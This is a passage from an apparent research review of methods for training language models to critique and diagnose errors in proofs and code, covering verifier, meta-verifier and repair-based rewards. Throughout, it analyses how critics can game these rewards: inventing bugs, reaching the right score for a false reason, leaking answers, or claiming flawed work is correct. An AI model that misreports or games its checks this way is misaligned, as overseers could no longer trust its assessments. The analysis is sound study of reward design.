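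CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing the same code, but it also invented more bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain false or trivial complaints. For example, if each complaint had an independent 20% chance of identifying the inserted bug, ten complaints would catch it 89% of the time, though most of them may be worthless.

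A reward for catching the bug alone would encourage such lists. Penalising every other complaint would be too harsh, because the original code may contain real bugs that nobody inserted. McAleese and colleagues adjusted the balance after training, by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" leaves open which setting would be best for training other models. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and wrote more thorough critiques than people working without it.

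### From inserted errors to the model's own

McAleese and colleagues found some transfer to natural errors. They tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT code in which a contractor had already found a bug. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. In automated tests, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, inserted errors helped mainly by making the ratings more accurate.

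A person had already noticed the natural bugs in that test, and contractors generally found them easier to spot than the inserted ones. Later results suggest that the skills of finding inserted and natural errors only partly overlap. For example, GPRM led o1-mini on inserted errors but not on natural ones. Transfer in the other direction also seems limited. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model on Lean labels, which come from natural errors, and it improved by 26.5 points on their own benchmark. On PRMBench, where the errors are inserted, its score for finding the first error rose only from 42.5% to 47.4%. The two benchmarks use different measures, so we can't compare the gains directly.

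None of these results shows that practice on inserted errors helps a model diagnose its own. A model's own errors may come from a gap in its knowledge that also prevents it from recognising them, whereas an inserted error can be one it would never make. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured could also hinder transfer. To measure transfer, one could train a model on inserted errors and compare its diagnoses of its own unaltered traces with human labels before and after training.

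Inserted errors could also be made more realistic. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors that resemble natural ones. Another option, used by Yee and colleagues, is to change an early step in the model's own trace and have the model continue from there. The later steps would then follow from the mistake, so no mismatch would reveal it. The reward could still use the known cause, although the continuation might add new errors that would need their own labels.

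## Having a second model check the named errors

A program can check a diagnosis against step labels or an inserted error because the error's location is already known. A model's own mistakes on new problems aren't labeled in this way, but a second model can read the diagnosis alongside the work and judge whether the named error exists. Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes and assesses mathematical proofs, around this idea.

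### The right score for an invented reason

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which had to summarise any problems it found and predict the score. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

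1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it followed the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on which problems the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a number that might be zero. A verifier that predicts 0 gets a reward of 1 whether it points to the division or to an imaginary gap in a sound induction. With only three scores to choose from, a verifier can also predict the right score fairly often by luck.

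Current models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 model-written proofs. Experts had already read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when the scoring also considered whether it located and explained the errors as the experts had. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 12.3 points, about a fifth of the credit for rejecting invalid proofs.

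### Checking the verifier's reasons

Shao and colleagues' remedy was to have the mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well. An analysis got 0 if every defect it cited was imaginary and 0.5 if some were real and some weren't. It got 1 if all the defects were real, the wording was accurate and the score followed from them. They used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the analysis and then rates the analysis. The verifier's new reward was

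R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response follows the format and 0 otherwise, R_score is the old reward for predicting the score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score can't make up for a false reason. The verifier that reported a nonexistent gap in the induction now gets 0. If it cites both the real division error and the nonexistent gap, it gets 0.5. Averaging the last two terms would have penalized false errors less, since a correct score with only false errors would still get 0.5.

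The meta-verifier's instructions are to ignore praise and examine only the defects the analysis cites. An analysis that finds nothing wrong counts as reasonable, however bad the proof is, so missing an error lowers the verifier's reward only through the predicted score. This makes the meta-verifier's job easier, because it checks a list of claims and never has to search the proof for errors.

But it also means an analysis can get full marks for citing one fatal error even if it misses three others. The cited error doesn't have to be the original mistake, either. An analysis of the duck problem could score the solution 0 because 16 eggs can't leave 41 to sell. That is a real defect, so the analysis could earn the full reward without mentioning the multiplication that caused it.

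### Rewarding a model for assessing its own proof

Shao and colleagues wanted the proof-writing model, which they call the generator, to make the same kind of assessment of its own work. At first it did this badly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-analysis and a score, with this reward:

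R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-analysis, which multiplies the accuracy of the generator's score by the meta-verification rating, as in the verifier's own reward. These are some of the possible outcomes when the format is correct:

| Proof | Self-analysis | Reward | Reward without the meta-check |
|---|---|---|---|
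| Sound (1) | Scores it 1, accurately | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Scores it 0.5 and names the real errors | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | Scores it 1 and reports no errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | Scores it 0 and names the real error | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | Scores it 0, with one real error and one invented | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | Scores it 0, with only an invented error | 0 | 0.24 |
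| Fatally flawed (0) | Scores it 1 and reports no errors | 0 | 0 |

The meta-check prevents the generator from earning 0.24 on any failed proof by scoring it 0 and making up an error, because the error it names has to be real. A good proof still earns far more than an accurate account of a bad proof's errors, so the generator has a strong incentive to write a sound proof when it can.

The reward also affects what the generator should do when it suspects a fatal flaw but can't find it. If the proof is flawed and the generator names an error that has a one-in-four chance of being real, its self-analysis earns 0.06 on average. The generator could instead score the proof 0 without naming any error. Under a literal reading of the meta-verifier's instructions, this analysis is rated 0.5 because the score doesn't match the defects listed, so it earns 0.12. Admitting that it can't find the error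 therefore earns more than guessing, unless the guess is more likely than not to be right. This is a sensible incentive, although Shao and colleagues don't discuss it.

On very hard problems, the low weight on the self-analysis stops mattering. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, whose standard formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 proofs in a group are fatally flawed and four have accurate self-analyses, those four get a reward of 0.24 and the rest get 0. After the division, the four get the same advantage as four right answers out of 16 would get under an answer checker. The model is therefore trained at full strength to identify its own errors, even on a problem it can't solve.

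However, the formula gives the proof's tokens the same advantage as the self-analysis tokens, so among failed attempts, training will reinforce flawed proofs whose errors are easy to describe. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their step-by-step critiques by giving the critique reward only to the critique's tokens.

### How well the named errors hold up

Shao and colleagues report that adding the meta-check raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. They would probably have risen whether the verifier learned to cite real errors or errors that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. The steady accuracy of the scores rules out the possibility that the verifier simply stopped reporting errors. But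 to know how much of the gain is real, we would need the mathematicians to rate new analyses from the verifier as it was before and after the meta-check was added.

There is even less evidence about the generator's diagnoses of its own proofs. Shao and colleagues say that on competition problems it did not fully solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs", but they give no figure. They do have evidence about its verdicts. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the generator wrote 32 proofs per problem, and the proofs it scored highest did markedly better than average, though the verifier again did the marking.

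The strongest results come from human graders. Using a large search over proofs and analyses, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The search mostly rewrote proofs in response to analyses that reported problems, so it relied heavily on the model's own criticism. It's hard to see how this would work so well if most of that criticism were invented. But Shao and colleagues don't report how the system performs without the meta-check, and a search that starts with 64 proofs and tests each one 64 times can succeed despite a lot of bad criticism.

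The three models are also not fully independent, because the final verifier does both verification and meta-verification, and the generator starts training from the verifier's weights. If all of them tend to accept a certain kind of bad argument, no part of the reward will correct this. The reward could even discourage a correct diagnosis. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1. A generator that finds the flaw and scores its proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, but it would have got 1.00 for claiming the proof was correct.

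One could measure invented errors directly with the two metrics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which compare the steps a verifier flags with human labels. The first, coverage, is the share of flawed proofs in which the verifier flags every wrong step. The second is the average number of correct steps it flags per proof.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the old expert-scored proofs no longer give the verifier enough practice on them. Shao and colleagues first helped the mathematicians by showing them several verifier analyses of each new proof. They noticed that the mathematicians were now mostly doing meta-verification, which is easier than finding errors from scratch and which language models also learn from fewer examples. So they automated it:

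1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model writes m meta-assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that survives the check, the proof gets the label 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

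In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but again give no figure.

Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier sometimes finds the flaw. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw in each analysis, and one confirmed analysis is enough to reject the proof. With 16 independent analyses, it will find the flaw at least once 97% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, all 16 analyses will miss the flaw 85% of the time, and the proof will get the label 1 unless a false alarm leads to its rejection. The next verifier is then rewarded for approving that proof and loses the reward if it finds the real flaw. The procedure can therefore teach a verifier to find errors more reliably if it already finds them sometimes, but it may also reinforce its failure to find the others.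 Having experts occasionally label proofs that passed every check would show how often flawed proofs are approved.

### A general-purpose judge of reflection

Training a meta-verifier takes many hours of expert work. Wang and colleagues do without one in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. In their first stage, self-critique fine-tuning, a model answers mathematics problems and then critiques its own answers. They keep only the critiques that are correct according to the known answer, and fine-tune the model on them. When the original answer was wrong, the kept critiques reach the right one.

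This filter doesn't check the stated error, so it has the same weakness as an outcome-only reward. On the remainder problem, it would keep a critique that wrongly named a misreading of the question as the error, as long as the critique gave 3 as the right answer.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and does try to check the reflection itself. A strong general-purpose model (they give GPT-4o as an example) reads the question and the full trace, then gives the reflections a single score from 0 to 10. It applies five principles:

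- Truthfulness: the reflection judges the earlier step correctly.
- Constructiveness: it proposes a valid correction or a next step.
- Specificity: it says exactly where the error is.
- Substantiveness: it does real checking, such as deriving a formula again.
- Information gain: it breaks a repetitive loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

Truthfulness matters most, so the judge may not give more than 2 to a reflection that invents an error or approves a wrong step. A vague remark that something is wrong should get 3 to 5, and a correct, specific diagnosis with a valid fix should get 6 to 8.

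| Model | Before training | After critique fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 42.5% | – |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 47.2% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 69.8% | – |

These figures are averages over four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. Critique fine-tuning did little for the smallest models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored higher than fine-tuning on the same number of the model's own successful solutions, which reached 59.1%.

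Wang and colleagues also compared rewards for training DeepScaleR-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at around 42–44% with either an outcome reward or the judge's score alone, and peaked near 49% with both. But they report a final accuracy of 44.2%, so the lasting advantage of combining the rewards could be small.

None of these figures measures whether the reflections name the right error. The closest test had the models critique another model's answers to AIME 2024 and correct them where needed. The 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 23.3% to 50.0%, whereas before any of this training it had lowered it to 20.0%. That's a big improvement, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The trained critic could also solve 63.1% of them on its own, so it could have corrected the answers without reading the faulty working. The paper's main measure of reflection,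 the Effective Reflection Ratio, doesn't show whether the reflections name the right error either, because it rises when answers improve.

The reward favours true diagnoses only if the judge can check them well enough. The judge has no reference answer, so it must work out whether the step was wrong. Suppose it scores at the middle of each band and catches a share d of specific but false diagnoses. It gives 1 to those it catches and 7 to those it misses, an average of 7 − 6d. A true but vague remark gets 4. If the judge catches fewer than half of the specific but false diagnoses, they earn more on average than a true but vague remark.

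GPT-4o may not be far above that threshold on hard problems. On ProcessBench, it located the first error in fewer than half of the flawed olympiad-level solutions. Checking one named error should be easier than searching a whole solution, so its success rate here is probably higher. Comparing the judge's scores with human ones would be the natural way to measure that rate, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

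More recent tests on advanced proofs also suggest caution. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. The standard language models missed the false statements embedded in the flawed proofs and raised pedantic objections to the valid ones. The paper's more elaborate system accepted eight of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one because a stated condition, read literally, allows zeros where the proof needs to divide. The human expert had followed an unstated convention that rules out the zeros. A judge may therefore need to know a field's conventions to tell whether a specific complaint names a real error.

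### Giving the checker something to compare with

Checking a critique is easier when the checker can compare it with a known solution or an expert's notes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used reference solutions to produce training data for a verifier. They gave a small language model a problem, a solution attempt and the reference solution. The model had to explain step by step why the attempt was right or wrong, then end with "True" or "False". They kept the critique only if this verdict was correct.

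They then checked the content of two samples of 30 kept critiques by hand. It was accurate in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other. So even when the critic had seen the correct solution and reached the right verdict, about one critique in five contained a mistake. (The samples are small, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.)

The paper's example critique has this problem. The question asks for the minimum number of games 16 teams must play so that, among any three teams, at least two have played each other. The critique correctly rejects an answer of 65 and gives the right one, 56. But when it restates the condition in terms of games not played, it gets the condition backwards, requiring that no three teams have all played one another. The filter can't catch this error because the critique's final verdict is right.

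After fine-tuning on the critiques, Yang and colleagues trained the verifier with a reward for the True or False verdict alone. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, it learned to answer "False" to nearly everything, so they had to use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Kong and colleagues faced a similar imbalance and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to give their verifier more correct work to accept. Choosing the most common of 16 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 55.7% accuracy, and weighting the vote by the verdicts of Yang and colleagues' finished verifier raised it to 58.2%. The voting used only the verdicts, so this gain is little evidence of whether the critiques named the right errors.

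Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier compares a model's analysis of a proof with experts' notes on the proof's errors. It looks for both missed errors and bad reasons, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. That figure doesn't show how reliable DeepSeek's meta-verifier is, because comparing two accounts of a proof is much easier than judging the mathematics unaided. Using the meta-verifier's judgement as a reward, they trained a verifier with about 2,000 expert annotations. Their final system accepts a proof only if eight separate runs of the verifier all accept it. Its verdicts reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's.

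Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train reward models to compare two responses to a request, write a critique and choose the better response. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly even if its critique is bad. They had 60,000 pairs of responses, but human critiques for only 12,000. They used these critiques to train one model to list the key points that a good critique should cover, so that it could do the same for the other 48,000 pairs. A second model labels each key point as correctly covered, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique.

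If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of five points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would raise the score to 6/8, or 0.75, so omitting a point is better than misstating it. The reward is 1 + λq if the model chooses the better response and 0 if it doesn't, however good the critique is. Here q is the critique's score and λ sets how much it counts.

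GPT-5.5 measured the effect by comparing the trained models' critiques with human ones. When a 12-billion-parameter model chose correctly, its critique was unreliable 25.8% of the time if it was trained without q in the reward, and 17.1% of the time if q was included. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because the judge was a separate model and was given a human critique for comparison. But the task is quite different from self-diagnosis, because the human critiques mostly concern why one response is better than another, which may have little to do with finding a false step.

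DeepSeek's meta-verifier penalises invented errors but doesn't directly penalise missed ones. EnGRICH penalises missed points but labels only the points on its list, so it doesn't directly penalise a critique for adding a false complaint about something else. A reward for diagnosis should penalise both missed and invented errors.

### Errors that come with evidence

The checker's job also gets easier if the critic has to supply evidence. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, require every critique to include a witness, which is evidence of the error that a checker can test by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample to a claimed lemma or a test case on which a piece of code fails. For the remainder problem, it could be the line 192 = 7 × 27 + 3, which a checker can verify with one multiplication and one addition,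 without understanding the rest of the solution.

Marro and colleagues designed this to compare models on questions too hard for people to grade. Models write questions for one another, answer them and criticise the answers. Other models then judge each disputed claim, and a person decides when the judges disagree. An answer stands if no critique of it succeeds. The guarantee is one-sided because a valid witness to an error proves that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the critics didn't find an error.

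In a trial with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, even weak models judged these disputes well. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a single model, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering the questions. A ranking can stay stable even if some individual decisions are wrong, and the judges could also read a debate between the critic and the model that gave the answer. Still, the result is encouraging for meta-verification because it suggests that a checker can be much weaker than the model it checks, provided that the claims are narrow enough.

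Nobody in this trial trained a model to produce witnesses, but a training reward could give the model credit for a diagnosis only if its witness passed the check. For code and arithmetic, an ordinary program could do the checking, which would remove the risk of accepting a persuasive but false explanation. The reward would also need to penalize false claims. In the trial, a critique succeeded if it named one valid error, whatever else it claimed, so Marro and colleagues reserved the right to reject critiques with too many claims, though no model submitted one.

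Some real errors have no simple witness. For example, a proof may rely on a true lemma without proving it, so no counterexample exists. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out a format that covers such gaps. For each alleged error, the critic must quote the exact text, explain why the step fails, and show how the failure affects the conclusion. If a justification is missing, the critic must name what still needs proving and can't just write "not shown". A program can check the location using the quotation, but the explanation still needs a competent judge.

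A witness can also be valid without showing where the error began. In the duck problem, a program can confirm that 41 eggs is more than 16, but this doesn't identify the multiplication as the mistake. Similarly, a failing test proves that a function is wrong without showing which line to change.

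## Rewarding a diagnosis when the repair works

A checker that judges named errors can accept a false one. If the problem has a known answer, training can instead test whether the diagnosis helps to fix the solution. One model, the critic, writes a critique of a solution. Another, the reviser, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and writes n new solutions. An answer checker finds that k of them are right, and the critique earns

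reward = k / n

Suppose a critique of the duck problem points out that the first step should subtract the three eggs, not multiply by three. If the reviser then reaches $18 in seven of eight revisions, the critique gets a reward of 0.875, without anyone having to label the mistake. Most of these methods train the critic and leave the reviser's weights fixed.

### RefCritic's two rewards

RefCritic's fine-tuned critics reached better verdicts, but their critiques hardly helped with revision. Tang and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning with two rewards:

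R_j + λR_r

R_j is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of revisions that are right, but it counts only when the critic rejected a wrong solution. With λ = 1, a critic that correctly rejects a solution receives a reward of 1.75 if six of eight revisions are right and 1 if none are.

They trained two critics, one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and used an unchanged copy of the same model as each critic's reviser. The critic wrote eight critiques of each solution, and the reviser wrote eight revisions for each critique, or 64 per solution. Because this takes a lot of compute, they set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps, which required no revisions, and to 1 for the last 300.

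On ProcessBench, the two critics averaged 68.0 and 77.1, compared with 49.7 and 68.8 for the original models when simply asked for the first wrong step. RefCritic's training used no step labels, so this is good evidence that a critic can learn to locate errors without them. But Tang and colleagues don't give ProcessBench scores for critics trained with the verdict reward alone, so we can't tell how much the repair reward contributed.

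They do separate the two rewards when measuring the Qwen model's accuracy after one critique and revision:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

With the same amount of training, the repair reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the verdict reward added 4.6 to 7.0. Better verdicts help directly here, because the reviser changes a solution only if the critic rejects it.

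### Repair rewards and verdicts

A critic rewarded only for repairs can still be poor at judging whether a solution is right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school problems, using three such rewards separately. The first rewarded a right revision, and the second subtracted the correctness of the original solution from that reward. The third gave 1.0 for fixing a wrong solution but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong solutions and made them worse on the other kind. The first two made the critic too reluctant to suggest changes, and the third made it too eager.

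It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects because, as with SCoRe's bonus, subtracting a score that is already fixed doesn't change the average update. Xi and colleagues got better results by first training the model to give verdicts, then rewarding verdicts and repairs together.

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve problems and critique its solutions. A critique receives a reward of 0.7 if it correctly judges whether the solution is right. This reward is noisy because the model can guess correctly half the time. To reduce the noise, they have the model revise the solution n times using the critique. If k revisions are right, the critique receives an extra 0.7 × k/n if it rejected the original solution, or 0.1 × k/n if it accepted it. They used n = 1 to limit computation.

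They report that this improved both the answers and the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they show the gains only in graphs and don't check whether the critiques named the right errors. A single revision is also a noisy measure of how useful a critique is. If a critique that rejects an answer leads to a right one 60% of the time, it still earns an extra reward of either 0.7 or nothing, depending on that one revision.

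As written, the extra term also rewards some false rejections. If the critic rejects a right solution and the reviser keeps the right answer, the critique gets a reward of 0.7, nearly as much as the 0.8 for accepting it. Suppose revisions succeed 90% of the time after a false rejection and 30% after a correct one. The critic would then get more reward on average by rejecting any solution it is less than about 84% sure is right. That threshold would be 50% with the verdict reward alone and about 57% with RefCritic's rewards.

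### Tests instead of answers

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the repair signal to code in a method called CTRL. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on critiques it had written with access to test results. Then they used GRPO with eight critiques per program and one revision per critique. A critique earned 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems:

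| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first programs) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
| CTRL, fine-tuned only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.4 points, about 2.2 of them from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.2 from fixing more incorrect ones. The critic also raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, which it had not trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0%.

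### Rewarding a model's reflection on its own failure

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both diagnosis and repair. When the model fails a task, it is told that it failed and asked for a short reflection on what went wrong. It then tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the reflection.

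| Model and task | First try, untrained | After reflection, untrained | First try, trained | After reflection, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, function calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the share of failures fixed by the second attempt rose from about 9% to 15%. First-try accuracy also rose, even though the model hasn't written a reflection at that point. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the training improved reasoning in general. Another possibility is that the model learned to work on the solution inside its reflection, since the prompt doesn't forbid this.

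In the paper's example, the reflection is also shorter and more general after training. General advice such as "use every number exactly once" can help with a retry without identifying the mistake in the first attempt.

### From a successful repair to a true diagnosis

A successful revision supports a diagnosis only if success is more likely after a true diagnosis than after a false one. Suppose half of a critic's diagnoses are true, and the reviser succeeds 85% of the time after a true one and 60% after a false one. A success then raises the probability that the diagnosis is true from 50% to only 59%. If the success rates were 40% and 5%, a success would raise that probability to 89%. A successful revision is therefore most informative on problems that the reviser can rarely solve alone but can often solve with help.

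A capable reviser can ignore a false diagnosis and solve the problem again. CTRL repaired about 5.1% of the wrong programs on CodeContests. The first programs were right 7.9% of the time, so one fresh attempt at each failed problem could have repaired up to 7.9% if all the problems were equally hard. The problems surely varied in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but Xie and colleagues don't report it. CTRL's revisions were less similar to the original programs than revisions after self-critique were (0.31 against 0.48 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). This could mean that CTRL found deeper flaws, or that it prompted more fresh starts. The fine-tuning data encouraged critiques that asked for a fresh start when a program failed every test.

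A critique can also supply so much of the solution that its diagnosis hardly matters. One of CTRL's published critiques concerns a program that must count the substrings of a binary string with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each kind correctly and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. The critique mentions the overlap but also falsely claims that the program "does not consider every possible substring". It then recommends checking every substring with nested loops. A reviser that follows this advice can write a correct but slower program without understanding the double counting.

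Conversely, a true diagnosis may receive no reward because the reviser can't use it. After revision with the better RefCritic critic, the Qwen model still got 79% of AIME 2025 answers wrong. If none of the eight critiques of a solution leads to a successful revision, true and false diagnoses receive the same repair reward. The critic still receives RefCritic's verdict reward for correctly rejecting the solution, but it receives the same reward if its explanation is false.

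*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reviser matters in writing tasks. Given the same critique, a larger reviser followed it more closely and improved the text more. When the critic was made larger and the reviser stayed the same, the critiques scored higher for quality but the revisions hardly improved on average. Language models supplied all these scores, but the results still suggest that critiques can't be compared by their success rates if different revisers used them.

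### Separating a useful diagnosis from a fresh solution

The simplest control is to subtract the reviser's success rate without a critique from its success rate with one. In the runs without a critique, the reviser should still be told that the solution is wrong, since that alone may help. If it then solves the duck problem in 60 of 100 revisions, the rate to subtract is 60%.

A second control gives the same critique to the reviser with a different wrong solution to the problem. For example, another solution might correctly leave nine eggs but then add the $2 price instead of multiplying by it. Suppose the reviser also fixes this one 60 times out of 100 without a critique. These results are invented:

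| Critique of the solution that multiplied by three | Right revisions of that solution | Gain over no critique | Gain when used on the other solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "You misread how many eggs the ducks lay" | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| True: "The first step should subtract three, not multiply by three" | 85 | +25 | +2 |
| Leak: "The answer is $18" | 97 | +37 | +37 |

Rewarding raw success gives the false critique 0.60. Subtracting the baseline reduces this to zero, but the leak still gets the largest reward. Subtracting the last column as well leaves 0 for the false critique, 23 for the true one and 0 for the leak.

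In GRPO, subtracting 60 from the reward for every critique of the same solution doesn't change the training, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward. The subtraction does matter when researchers compare critics, choose critiques for fine-tuning or require a minimum gain before giving any reward. The value in the last column differs between critiques, so subtracting it does change the training. However, the other solution must contain a different mistake. Otherwise, a correct diagnosis could help repair both solutions and lose reward as a result.

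A related check, better suited to evaluation than to training, is to replace the critique with one written for another solution. If the reviser does just as well with the substitute, the original critique's specific claims aren't helping.

Forbidding the answer in the critique removes the most obvious leaks, but the ban needs exceptions. In the remainder problem, a full diagnosis explains that 192 leaves a remainder of 3, which is also the final answer. A filter for answers would also miss the advice to use nested loops, which gives a method but no answer.

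A stricter control lets the reviser change only the named step and then continue from there, so it can't start the whole solution again. This needs the same rules and comparison runs as the step-correction test and, like that test, doesn't check the stated cause. (Some training methods also resume from a diagnosed step.)

### Which controls the published systems use

CTRL and RefCritic tell the critic not to give the answer, and Tang and colleagues also filtered their fine-tuning data to remove critiques that might reveal it. The published prompts for second-order rollout and Reflect, Retry, Reward don't include this instruction. None of the four systems subtracts the success rate of a retry without a critique, swaps critiques between solutions, or limits the reviser to the step named in the critique.

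Some other systems also subtract a baseline, but it isn't always the one needed here, the success rate of a fresh attempt. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) rewards improvement over the original score, much like the second reward in Critique-RL. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a wrong original scores zero, so a correct fresh solution earns full credit even if the diagnosis was false. *MADA-RL* (2026), whose critics answer the question themselves, subtracts the average accuracy of the models that answered first, which is closer to the success rate of a fresh attempt.

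In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) train a critic to advise another model partway through a multi-step task. They considered comparing results with and without the critique but kept the plain success reward. The critic raised a small model's success rate on one set of research questions from 21.6% to 46.9%. They warn that on short tasks without tools, the critic's best strategy may be to solve the problem itself and tell the other model to copy the solution.

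Kim and colleagues control for a reviser that ignores the critique. A language model reads the original text, the critique and the revision, then scores whether the weakness was real, whether the reviser followed the critique and whether the targeted aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score outperformed critics trained only on revision quality or only on critique quality. The score depends on the judge recognising a real weakness, so it has the same main vulnerability as using a second model to check named errors.

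## Using the diagnosed step to decide what to train

A diagnosis can be useful in training even if it never earns a reward. If a model can identify "192 ≡ 1" as the step where an attempt at the remainder problem went wrong, the training procedure can replace that line, restart just before it, or penalise it alone, whereas GRPO would penalise the whole attempt. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. Using diagnoses for credit assignment can make a model better at solving problems, but whether the model also gets better at diagnosis depends on whether training rewards accurate diagnoses or has the model imitate them.

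### Replacing the faulty step

In *InT* (short for "intervention training"), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare its own failed solution with a reference solution. The model checks each step, finds the first wrong one and writes a single step to replace it. On the duck problem, it might replace 16 × 3 = 48 with 16 − 3 = 13. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.

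They tested the replacements on 334 hard competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model continued from several different starting points:

| What the model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Its solution up to and including the named error | 29 | 0.07% |
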